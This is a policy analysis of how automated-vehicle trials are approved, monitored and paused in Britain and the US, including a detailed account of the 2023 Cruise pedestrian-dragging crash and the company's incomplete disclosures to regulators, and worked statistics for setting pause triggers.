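The company can apply to renew between six and two months before the permit expires. With a 12-month permit, it has at most ten months of driving to report. At their planned mileage, the ten cars would have covered about 167,000 miles by then. Even if there had been no injury crashes, DVSA could use the rule of three to exclude only injury-crash rates above 18 per million miles, which is 4.5 times the illustrative human rate. It would have to base much of its renewal decision on near misses, complaints and how the company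 had handled problems.

### How the assessors test a safety case

The VCA's method follows a draft United Nations regulation on automated driving systems. VCA assessors first check whether the company's safety management system works in practice and whether the company can produce trustworthy evidence, including from simulation. They then assess the safety case and run some of their own tests on roads, on tracks and in simulation.

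These spot tests can show that a company has misreported its results or built a poor simulator, but not how often the ADS fails. If a car passed 100 independent tests of giving way to pedestrians, its failure rate could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. The tests are more useful if the assessors choose cases the company hasn't seen and compare each result with what the company's simulator predicted.

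Assessors also inspect the operator. They read its procedures, then visit the site before the launch to see whether staff follow them. At the ten-car company, assessors could ask a remote assistant to deal with a lost connection, or call the emergency number while every assistant is busy.

The European Union introduced similar rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022. Its approval authorities audit the manufacturer's safety management system, review its safety evidence and test the vehicle. This approach suits software better than a single fixed test, because a manufacturer could tune its ADS to pass a known test. But the decision depends heavily on the assessors' skill. Two authorities could disagree, for example, about whether the same safety case has good enough evidence on night driving.

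### Six weeks for local consent

A company that wants to run a taxi-like service in England needs consent from every licensing authority in whose area it will operate. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), each authority has six weeks to answer yes or no once DVSA sends a formal request. An authority that doesn't reply, or that refuses without giving written reasons, is treated as having consented.

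If it refuses properly, DVSA can't grant the permit and the application ends. The company has no specific legal right of appeal, although it could try to dispute the decision in other ways.

Any bargaining has to happen before the formal request, because after that the council can only accept or reject the application as written. Suppose the ten-car company's council would accept the service if the cars stayed away from the ambulance entrance and the fleet didn't grow beyond ten. The council should get both limits written into the application. DVSA could then treat a larger fleet as a breach of the permit's agreed scope, but the council would have to rely on DVSA to act.

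The authority may consider local transport policy, parking, hours of operation, accessibility and what the cars do between trips. The guidance says the authority doesn't need to assess whether the cars can drive safely, which is the national agencies' responsibility.

Whether the company needs local consent depends on the kind of service it runs, not on how risky the cars are. If it ran its cars like a bus service, it would need local consent only where a public body controls the bus network through franchising. In March 2026 the only such bodies were Transport for London (TfL) and Transport for Greater Manchester. In most other places, the same cars could pass the same school without the local authority's consent, although DVSA would still consult any traffic authority it thought the service would substantially affect.

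The rules also vary within the United Kingdom. Scottish and Welsh ministers are responsible for permits for taxi-like services in their own countries, and Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026) notes that the pilot scheme excludes Northern Ireland.

### London's first months under the scheme

The permit regulations took effect on 15 May 2026. By mid-October, none of the three groups planning driverless services in London (Waymo, Wayve with Uber, and Baidu with Lyft's Freenow) had formally applied to DVSA, according to *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout* (Wright, 2026). In its evidence to the London Assembly, the industry association techUK had referred to pilot applications "now under consideration", but it may have meant discussions before a formal application.

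Uber and Wayve used an older route for the service they launched in September. TfL granted their cars private hire licences in August (Ingham, 2026, *TfL licenses robotaxis for supervised Uber trips in London*). These licences require a human driver. The service launched with 12 cars, on an app with about 45,000 other licensed drivers in London, according to Kersley. TfL later cleared modifications for trials of up to 15 cars (EconoTimes, 2026, *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap*).

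Popa says the companies kept human drivers for a legal reason, not a technical one. Their licence does require a driver, but that doesn't explain why they chose it. An APS permit can also cover a trial with a safety driver, so they could have used the new scheme instead. They probably found private hire licensing quicker and more predictable, since TfL hadn't published its guidance on consent. To remove the drivers, they would also have had to satisfy the VCA that the cars could drive themselves. Their choice of licence doesn't show whether the cars could have passed that assessment.

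The government had promised driverless services in London by spring 2026, and people disagree about who caused the delay. According to Kersley, anonymous sources told the Financial Times that TfL was responsible because it had not produced its guidelines. Kersley himself also points to disputes inside TfL, political rivalry at City Hall and the limits of the technology. As of mid-October, no company had made the application that would lead DVSA to ask for TfL's consent, so TfL's six weeks had not begun. The missing guidelines could well discourage companies from applying, however.

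Freenow and Baidu began testing in the London borough of Brent on 28 July with safety operators in their cars. They expect to offer public rides in 2027 but haven't said whether these will be driverless.

### Who should control permits in London

Transport for London (TfL) can refuse consent, but it has little control once it has agreed. According to Wright, TfL's strategy director, Christine Calderato, told the London Assembly that it would have "no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street". If driverless cars began to block bus lanes, TfL would have to ask the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency to act.

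The Assembly's transport committee wants the government to let TfL issue permits, withdraw them and limit the number of cars. Mayor Sadiq Khan is also seeking more powers and has raised the possibility of a cap. In a YouGov survey of 1,053 Londoners for the committee, 42% opposed driverless passenger services and 29% supported them.

Connick explains why the government is keeping permits national. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, recommended a national system because issuing permits requires specialist knowledge and consistent standards. They also thought existing licences were poorly suited to driverless cars. For example, the difference between a car club and a private hire company becomes unclear if a hired car can drive itself to the customer's destination. The government has no plans to change Transport for London's role but will review the arrangements as services grow.

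The argument about expertise is strong for software. It would be wasteful for every council to hire people to assess pedestrian detectors, and a car that is safe enough to cross a junction in Leeds shouldn't need a different standard of proof in Bristol. The argument is much weaker for fleet size and pick-up points. TfL knows more than DVSA about which streets are congested, and it could limit the number of cars there without reviewing a safety case. The government could keep the driving assessment national and give local authorities continuing power over fleet size and pick-up points.

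### California's staged permits

Under California's current rules, a company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles even for a trial with a safety driver. It needs further permits to remove the safety driver and to deploy commercially, and approval from the state's utilities regulator to sell rides.

The ten-car company would therefore have to deal with a regulator about a year earlier than in Britain, assuming it spent that year on supervised testing. The DMV could refuse or restrict the trial before the first car went out. Approving trials in stages also gives the regulator some experience with a company before the safety drivers leave. That experience is still limited evidence of how safe the ADS is, since a clean supervised record may owe more to the drivers.

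California cities have less power over automated vehicle services than English licensing authorities do. San Francisco's transport agency could describe the blocked ambulances of December 2025 in a filing to the utilities regulator, but it couldn't veto Waymo's service. An English licensing authority with the same evidence could refuse consent to a new service, though it couldn't withdraw consent from an existing one.

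The DMV can also restrict part of a service. In November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, where the known problem was construction zones, but let them keep running on city streets. DVSA can vary a permit as well as withdraw it, so it may be able to impose similar limits, but this is untested because no British service has a permit.

### US federal self-certification

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, doesn't approve a new car before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal standards for equipment such as brakes and airbags. NHTSA can investigate later and order a recall. None of these standards measures how well an ADS drives.

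Some of the standards assume that a car has controls for a human driver. Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, and in July 2026 NHTSA granted the company an exemption. Such an exemption deals mainly with the vehicle's equipment and doesn't establish that the ADS will brake for a child at a crossing. Britain's pilot scheme, by contrast, assesses the driving in detail but, for now, offers no easy route for a car without manual controls.

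By September 2026 NHTSA had also opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab, another vehicle designed without a steering wheel or pedals. An open investigation doesn't prove a fault, but under self-certification it may be the first time officials examine the company's evidence closely, and by then the company has already built the cars.

Self-certification lets a company improve its vehicle without waiting for an official to approve every change, and it lets the regulator concentrate on cars that show signs of trouble. Manufacturers can check ordinary equipment against published tests, but no such test exists for an ADS. A company can therefore certify its car while showing very little about the safety of the ADS, which is the main source of risk.

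### The NTSB's recommendations after Tempe

In its 2019 report on the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require companies testing automated vehicles on public roads to submit safety self-assessments. NHTSA would then evaluate whether each company had adequate safeguards, including ways to check that safety drivers were paying attention. At the time, submission was voluntary.

The NTSB also recommended that Arizona require companies to submit an application explaining how they would manage the risk of crashes and inattentive drivers. Independent experts would evaluate the application before the state granted a permit.

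The NTSB can't make rules, and NHTSA kept the self-assessments voluntary in the years that followed. In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes, which has produced much of the American data on automated vehicles. But companies file these reports after a crash, when somebody may already have been hurt. The NTSB wanted an official to look for weaknesses beforehand.

A mandatory assessment might not have stopped Uber's trial. The company had a phone ban, driver-facing cameras and at least three weeks of training, which might have satisfied an official who read only its policies. Asking how often supervisors watched the footage would have revealed the weakness quickly, and the official could then have made regular checks a condition of testing.

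Britain has a similar gap. The VCA would examine a driverless pilot in detail, but no official has to approve the safety case for a supervised trial like Uber's. The government could close part of the gap without a full permit system by requiring companies to submit evidence on a few things, such as surprise takeover tests and checks of driver footage. This would add work and delay for small trials. The extra work and delay seem easiest to justify for trials like the ten-car trial, which use ordinary streets at up to 30 mph and rely on the driver to prevent a death.

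### What an outside authority can judge

TRL's guidance on trials warns that local authorities often lack the expertise to interpret a safety case. They may also lack the time, since the external review of Google DeepMind's safety case took four person-months. One council official working full-time for six weeks would have about a third of that, and other applications would probably reduce it further.

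An authority can still judge a good deal if it asks questions that match its knowledge.

| Question about the ten cars | Who is well placed to judge | What they could check |
|---|---|---|
| Will a stopped car block the ambulance entrance? | Hospital, council and ambulance service | A live drill, with the time taken to clear the lane |
| Does the company avoid the school at busy times? | Council and school | The car's map and the school calendar |
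| Does the ADS detect children in the dark? | VCA | Raw test results and unannounced tests |
| Are serious crashes rarer than with human drivers? | Nobody, before a small trial | Only indirect evidence |

The limit in the last row also applies to national regulators. The VCA can judge whether the company's argument is sound and whether it conducted its tests honestly, but it has no mileage data that the company lacks. If it grants a VSO, it is accepting a well-supported prediction about serious crashes, so it should set conditions that limit the harm if the prediction is wrong.

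American results don't supply the missing evidence for London. In evidence to the London Assembly, Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when driverless services began there, questioned operators' safety claims. The committee also doubted that results from American cities would apply to London's more complex roads. That doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the cars would perform worse in London. Supervised testing there could provide better evidence if the companies published how often safety drivers had prevented a crash.

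### Publishing more of the safety case

The two shortened safety cases that TRL published in 2019 left out the risk ratings and test results, so a council with only those documents couldn't have checked the conclusions. If companies published more, councils could share the cost of expert advice, compare one company with another and learn from earlier trials. Researchers and rival engineers would also read the documents and may notice problems that an official would miss.

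Companies have some good reasons to object to publishing a full safety case. An attacker may learn from it how to confuse a sensor, and a competitor may learn how the ADS works. Engineers may also write less frankly if they expect a newspaper to quote their doubts, which would make the safety case less useful inside the company.

Sending the full version privately to a council doesn't entirely solve this. The 2023 code notes that people can use the Freedom of Information Act to request information held by public authorities. An authority may withhold material that would harm a company's commercial interests, but most exemptions require it to weigh the case for withholding against the public interest in disclosure. A cautious company might therefore show the council as little as possible.

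Much of the information a council needs isn't secret. The ten-car company could publish its acceptance criteria alongside the results, the streets and hours it has excluded, and the reviewer's unresolved findings. It could share the software design and security tests only with the VCA or an expert bound by a confidentiality agreement. Publishing "17 of 20 drivers stopped in time in the dark" would be embarrassing, but it would tell competitors almost nothing. If the cars later appeared outside the hospital at night, the council could point to that result and ask what had changed.

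## Getting operational data to decision-makers and acting on it

The ten-car company's chief executive approved the trial with conditions, such as driving only in daylight and stopping after an injury crash. She can enforce them only if she learns in time what the cars are doing.

Suppose a test car fails to give way to a cyclist, but the safety driver brakes and the cyclist is unhurt. The event has to pass through eight steps before it can change the trial.

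| Step | What should happen | What can go missing or arrive late |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor log | The car saves its recordings from before and after the takeover | If the ADS never recognised the cyclist, a search for "cyclist" won't find the event |
| Upload | The car sends a short clip at once and the full log from the depot | The clip may end too early, and the full log may wait in a queue |
| First human account | The second operator writes a note. In a driverless car, a remote assistant does | The note may say only "hard brake" |
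| Triage | An engineer on duty decides whether to investigate | The engineer may have seen only the clip |
| Severity rating | The engineer rates the harm that could have happened | A rating based on actual harm would call this event minor |
| Investigation | Engineers simulate what the car would have done without the driver | The cars keep driving while they work |
| Safety performance indicator | The event joins a count that the company compares with its safety case | A fleet average can hide a cluster outside the hospital |
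| Decision | The head of safety acts, and tells the chief executive and the board | A monthly summary may describe software the company has already replaced |

Seven handovers connect these steps. If each takes a working day, a fleet that drives 600 miles a day covers 4,200 miles before anyone decides what to do, which is more than 40% of the 10,000 miles the chief executive approved. The company should therefore set a deadline for each step. It should also let anyone who thinks an event is serious skip the remaining steps and phone the head of safety.

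The company's main indicator could be serious takeovers per 1,000 miles. A takeover counts as serious if simulation shows that the car would otherwise have had a collision or near miss. The board should see the rate, the raw count and the mileage, each broken down by street and software version.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise, which General Motors (GM) mostly owned, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators after the incident. Cruise published the firm's report, along with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent (Cruise, 2024).

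The Cruise car had nobody in it and was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman started crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She passed in front of the Cruise car and stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped.

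The automated vehicle stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then moved again to pull out of traffic, dragging the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled.

The second movement was an attempt to reach a minimal risk condition. Exponent traced it to a mistake about where the woman was. Just before the impact, the car's lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, so the ADS located her at the side of the car. Cruise had programmed its cars to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision like this one, but to pull over after a side collision. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stayed, but its map showed the edge of the lane in the wrong place. One of its cameras showed her legs the whole time, but the car stopped after 20 feet only because its wheels were turning at different speeds, which the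 ADS treated as a fault. Otherwise it could have continued for up to 100 feet.

Cruise said when it released the report that its car had "unavoidably" struck the woman. Exponent also thought the first impact may have been unavoidable. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) argues from Exponent's figures that the car could have stopped if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. She was then 6.6 metres away and the car was travelling at 18.4 mph. Braking at 7 m/s², it would have needed 4.8 metres to stop, which left about 0.2 seconds to react. The car took about half a second. A human driver would hardly have done better, but companies often cite fast reactions as an advantage of automated driving.

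A few seconds earlier, while the woman was crossing its own lane, the car sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph because it predicted that she would be out of the way in time. If it had slowed down instead, it would have had more time to respond to the Nissan driver's mistake.

### What Cruise knew overnight

The times below come from Quinn Emanuel's report and from notes on it by Luu.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
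| 9:29 pm | The crash. The car sends a three-second clip to remote assistants in Arizona, who connect to it within seconds |
| 9:32 pm | The car sends a 14-second video, which ends before the dragging |
| 9:49 pm | Cruise rates the crash as minor |
| 10:17 pm | Contractors reach the scene, and one takes more than 100 photos and videos |
| 11:31 pm | Cruise raises the crash to its highest severity level |
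| 12:53 am | Cruise publishes a statement about the Nissan's role |
| 2:14 am | The full 45-second video, which shows the dragging, is ready |
| 3:45 am | An engineer tells colleagues that the car moved again after the impact |
| 6:28 am | Staff receive an alert and a link to the full video |

The full video sat unwatched for more than four hours because Cruise's system alerted staff only after it had processed all the car's data.

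Cruise's remote assistants may have been the first to know what had happened. According to Cruise's notes of interviews on 10 and 12 October, one had seen the woman land on the bonnet and heard the bumps, and another had seen the car already pulling over. The assistants were contractors, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel found no sign that Cruise had asked them about the crash before those interviews. The firm could not interview them itself, so it couldn't confirm their accounts.

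The contractor who took the photos had noticed blood and skin two to three car lengths behind the car. Cruise told him to bring his phone in instead of posting the pictures to the usual online channel. He thought Cruise wanted to protect the woman's privacy. The pictures reached Cruise's incident database at 2:23 am.

Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, finally used the remote assistance data to work out what had happened. At 3:45 am he wrote in a 77-person channel that the car had driven on for one or two car lengths. He replied "I believe so" when a colleague asked whether the pedestrian had been under the car.

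The crisis team had spent much of the night on press coverage because the first news stories blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. Executives wrote that they were "under siege". At 6:45 am, senior leaders discussed the dragging and decided not to correct the company's statement. Staff kept telling reporters until well into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, and showed them a video that ended at the impact. Forbes reported the dragging on 6 October, after a local politician told its reporter about it.

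### The decision to keep driving

At 12:40 pm on 3 October, engineers and safety staff showed the senior leaders how the car had moved. They asked whether to ground the fleet until a quick fix could help the cars detect people underneath them. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that the data did not justify grounding the fleet, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". That evening the leaders disbanded the crisis team.

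Vogt argued that this was the first time Cruise's cars had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving. If such crashes were that rare, grounding the fleet for a few days would probably not prevent one.

The cars' record mostly described ordinary driving, but the engineers were worried about what a car does after it hits somebody. There had been almost no such collisions in five million miles, so the record couldn't show how often the cars would respond wrongly. The other cars had the same weakness, and nobody yet knew what else might trigger it. Grounding the fleet long enough to find out would have cost Cruise some fares and brought some bad publicity.

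Cruise's driverless cars stayed on California's roads for three more weeks, until the state's DMV suspended the company's permits. Cruise then paused driverless operations everywhere and recalled 950 automated driving systems. It said its new software would have kept the car still after the impact.

### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise planned to brief officials by playing the full video and letting it "speak for itself". Wood played it from his home computer over a poor internet connection. Notes from Cruise's preparation meeting for the NHTSA briefing describe the dragging as the "biggest issue". But the video failed during the briefing, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video less than three hours later.

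The DMV said Cruise had shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise staff who attended the meeting said they had played the whole video, and a forensic check of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Cruise did not send the DMV a copy until 13 October.

San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials watched the video that afternoon over a working connection. They noticed that the car had moved with the woman underneath and asked about it, and Cruise's staff confirmed it. People who could see the video were therefore able to learn this from it, and anyone at Cruise could have told those who couldn't see it in a single sentence.

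A Cruise employee briefed the state's utilities regulator, the CPUC, by phone. In a sworn statement the agency filed (CPUC, 2023), its analyst said the employee had described the car as stopping immediately and had not offered a video. The employee said he had offered one, and internal messages from later that month support his account. By both accounts, he did not mention the dragging.

According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, which later settled the matter, Cruise also left the dragging out of its written reports of 3 and 11 October, but mentioned it in a report of 3 November. NHTSA's form asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details".

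A paralegal drafted the first report without knowing about the dragging, although more than 100 of his colleagues knew. Koopman points out that the deputy general counsel and the communications director both approved the draft. Before the second report, the paralegal asked colleagues for any news about the incident, and about the woman in particular. One replied that there was none, meaning only that there was no news of her condition. The paralegal thought the reply covered the whole incident and filed the report without a lawyer's review.

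### Suspension, penalties and closure

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars' behaviour after a collision was unsafe and that Cruise had failed to disclose the second movement. Vogt resigned, eleven employees involved in the briefings left, and Cruise cut 24% of its staff.

| Date | Authority | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | CPUC | $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise withheld information |
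| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million, and regular safety reports for at least two years |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000, and a three-year agreement to defer prosecution |

Claims Journal (2024) reported that the first penalty was the maximum the CPUC could impose. The three penalties total about $2.1 million. The injured woman reportedly received between $8 million and $12 million (Koopman, 2024, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*).

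The investigations differ on whether Cruise meant to mislead anyone. Quinn Emanuel, working for Cruise and GM, found in January 2024 that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Cruise accepted the firm's conclusions and recommendations, according to *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* (Hill, 2024). Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The charge concerned the written report, so Cruise's staff may still have intended to show regulators the whole video.

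Luu argues that Cruise's behaviour was normal for a technology company, and probably more open than most. That may well be true, and it is a reason for a company moving from software into vehicles to learn how regulated industries report accidents before it has one.

On 10 December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work, citing the time and resources required. The announcement doesn't show how much the crash contributed to the decision. Koopman thinks the failure to disclose the dragging did more than the crash itself to shut down Cruise's operations in 2023.

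### Koopman's lessons for other operators

Koopman credits Cruise with programming the car to assume that an object it couldn't identify might be a person, which is why it braked hard. He also credits Cruise with having the car alert the remote assistants automatically and with quickly assembling a crisis team.

Koopman's main technical recommendation is that a car that may have hit somebody should wait for a human to check before it moves. Cruise's car requested remote help but did not wait for it. Koopman suspects that Cruise wanted its cars to clear the road quickly because the city had complained so often about blocked streets. Stationary cars can delay ambulance crews, as Waymo's have, but a rule that applies only after a possible collision with a person would rarely block a street.

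He also found no sign that Cruise or its contractors had called the emergency services. A bystander called them about two minutes after the crash. He recommends that remote assistants call the emergency services whenever somebody may be hurt, and that a company's response plan specify what the assistants must tell the crisis team. Cruise had a plan, but its staff abandoned it because it was "too manually intensive". A company can discover such problems beforehand by practising its plan.

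Koopman relied on reports that Cruise had commissioned and partly redacted, and he wrote after the outcome was known. Some of the design choices he criticises may have looked sensible in September 2023. The case for telling regulators about the dragging doesn't depend on hindsight, because Cruise staff had identified the dragging as the main issue before they met NHTSA.

### American crash-reporting rules in 2023

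NHTSA's crash-reporting order applied to Cruise because the automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Companies had to file a first report within one day, update it within ten days, and update it again when they learned something important.

Those deadlines come from the version of April 2023, so a company should check the order's current text before it relies on them.

California has its own collision form, on which companies must describe the crash. Cruise did not file one in October 2023 because it understood that the form applied only to cars operating under a testing permit, and its car was operating under a deployment permit. If Cruise was right, California required a more detailed report of a minor collision in a trial than of a severe injury in a commercial service.

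The author of a crash report needs to know what happened. Quinn Emanuel recommended that a chief safety officer or senior engineer approve each report together with a lawyer who knows the regulations. The ten-car company could also have the person who reviewed the full video sign the description.

### Setting a trigger for a pause

NHTSA's settlement required Cruise to report every 90 days on its safety indicators, their thresholds, and the results that would make it cut back operations. If a company sets such thresholds in advance, it doesn't have to debate them right after a crash.

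Suppose the ten-car company's safety case assumes 2 serious interventions per 1,000 miles. If they happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of exactly k in 1,000 miles is

e^(−2) × 2^k / k!

The probabilities for 0 to 5 add up to 98.3%, so the chance of 6 or more is about 1.7%. If the company counts 6, it has either had bad luck or assumed too low a rate, and it should pause the cars until it has investigated which.

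The table shows how often different triggers would cause a pause in any one block of 1,000 miles.

| Pause at | Rate is still 2 (false alarm) | Rate has doubled to 4 | Rate has risen to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 5.3% | 37% | 90% |
| 6 or more | 1.7% | 21% | 81% |
| 8 or more | 0.1% | 5% | 55% |

A trigger of 6 will usually catch a large deterioration within 1,000 miles, but it will catch a doubled rate only about 20% of the time. Over 5,000 miles, it would catch a doubled rate about 70% of the time.

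False alarms also add up when the company checks repeatedly. The approved 10,000 miles contain ten blocks, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.983¹⁰ ≈ 15%

Over a year of 200,000 miles, at least one cluster is almost certain. If the company instead checks the latest 1,000 miles after every serious intervention, the chance of a cluster in the first 10,000 miles rises to roughly 36%, because clusters that straddle two blocks also count. This method also finds real problems sooner.

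A trigger of 8 would cut that 36% to about 5%, but the company would miss many real problems. For ten cars, the false alarms are worth accepting because a day's pause loses only 600 miles of testing.

A company with thousands of cars would strand passengers by pausing them all, so it needs triggers for each city or type of road.

The count is only as current as the slowest simulation. If engineers take three days to get to each takeover, the count lags the trial by 1,800 miles of driving.

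No count would have stopped Cruise's fleet, because there was only one crash. The ten-car company therefore also needs events that cause a pause the first time they happen:

- a test car touches a pedestrian or cyclist
- a car moves after a collision before a human has checked around it
- the brake pedal fails to override the ADS
- the ADS drives outside its ODD without handing over or stopping

### Violations that cause no crash

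Some dangerous driving never appears in a crash report. Automated vehicles have driven past stopped school buses, for example, but NHTSA's crash-reporting order covers such a violation only if there is a crash. NHTSA's settlement with Cruise, however, required the company to report traffic violations every 90 days, including ones that had not led to a citation.

Waymo and the district had to combine their data to judge whether the repair had worked, because the district knew about violations and Waymo's logs could show how many stopped buses its cars had met. If the cars had been passing one stopped bus in 100, Waymo would have needed about 300 encounters without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. NHTSA's crash reports would not have included any of these violations unless a car had hit something.

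### Stopping and restarting the fleet

At Cruise, engineers could ask for a pause but had to persuade two executives. The ten-car company should reverse this, so that a pause takes effect immediately and lasts until somebody with authority ends it. The trial manager can already pause the fleet, but he also wants the cars to accumulate miles. The head of safety and the engineer on duty need the same power, and nobody should have to justify a pause before ordering it. Stopping is simple because the safety drivers can drive the cars back to the depot by hand.

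Restarting a trial should be harder than stopping it. The DMV wouldn't consider lifting Cruise's suspension until the company provided the cause of the crash, evidence that it had tested its changes, a new hazard analysis for pedestrians and similar road users, and an explanation of why it hadn't shared complete data at first. The ten-car company could require the same of itself and have its outside reviewer check the answers. If engineers can't find the cause of a fault, the company should exclude the conditions in which it appeared from the trial, or keep its cars off the road.

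The first miles after a restart also test whether the repair worked. Uber restarted on a one-mile loop in 2018, and the ten-car company could begin with two cars. Suppose a fault had raised serious interventions from 2 to 6 per 1,000 miles. If the company allows no more than 3 in the first 1,000 miles after the repair, software that has returned to the old rate has an 86% chance of passing, and software that still has the fault has a 15% chance. The other eight cars should stay in the depot until the two have finished the test.
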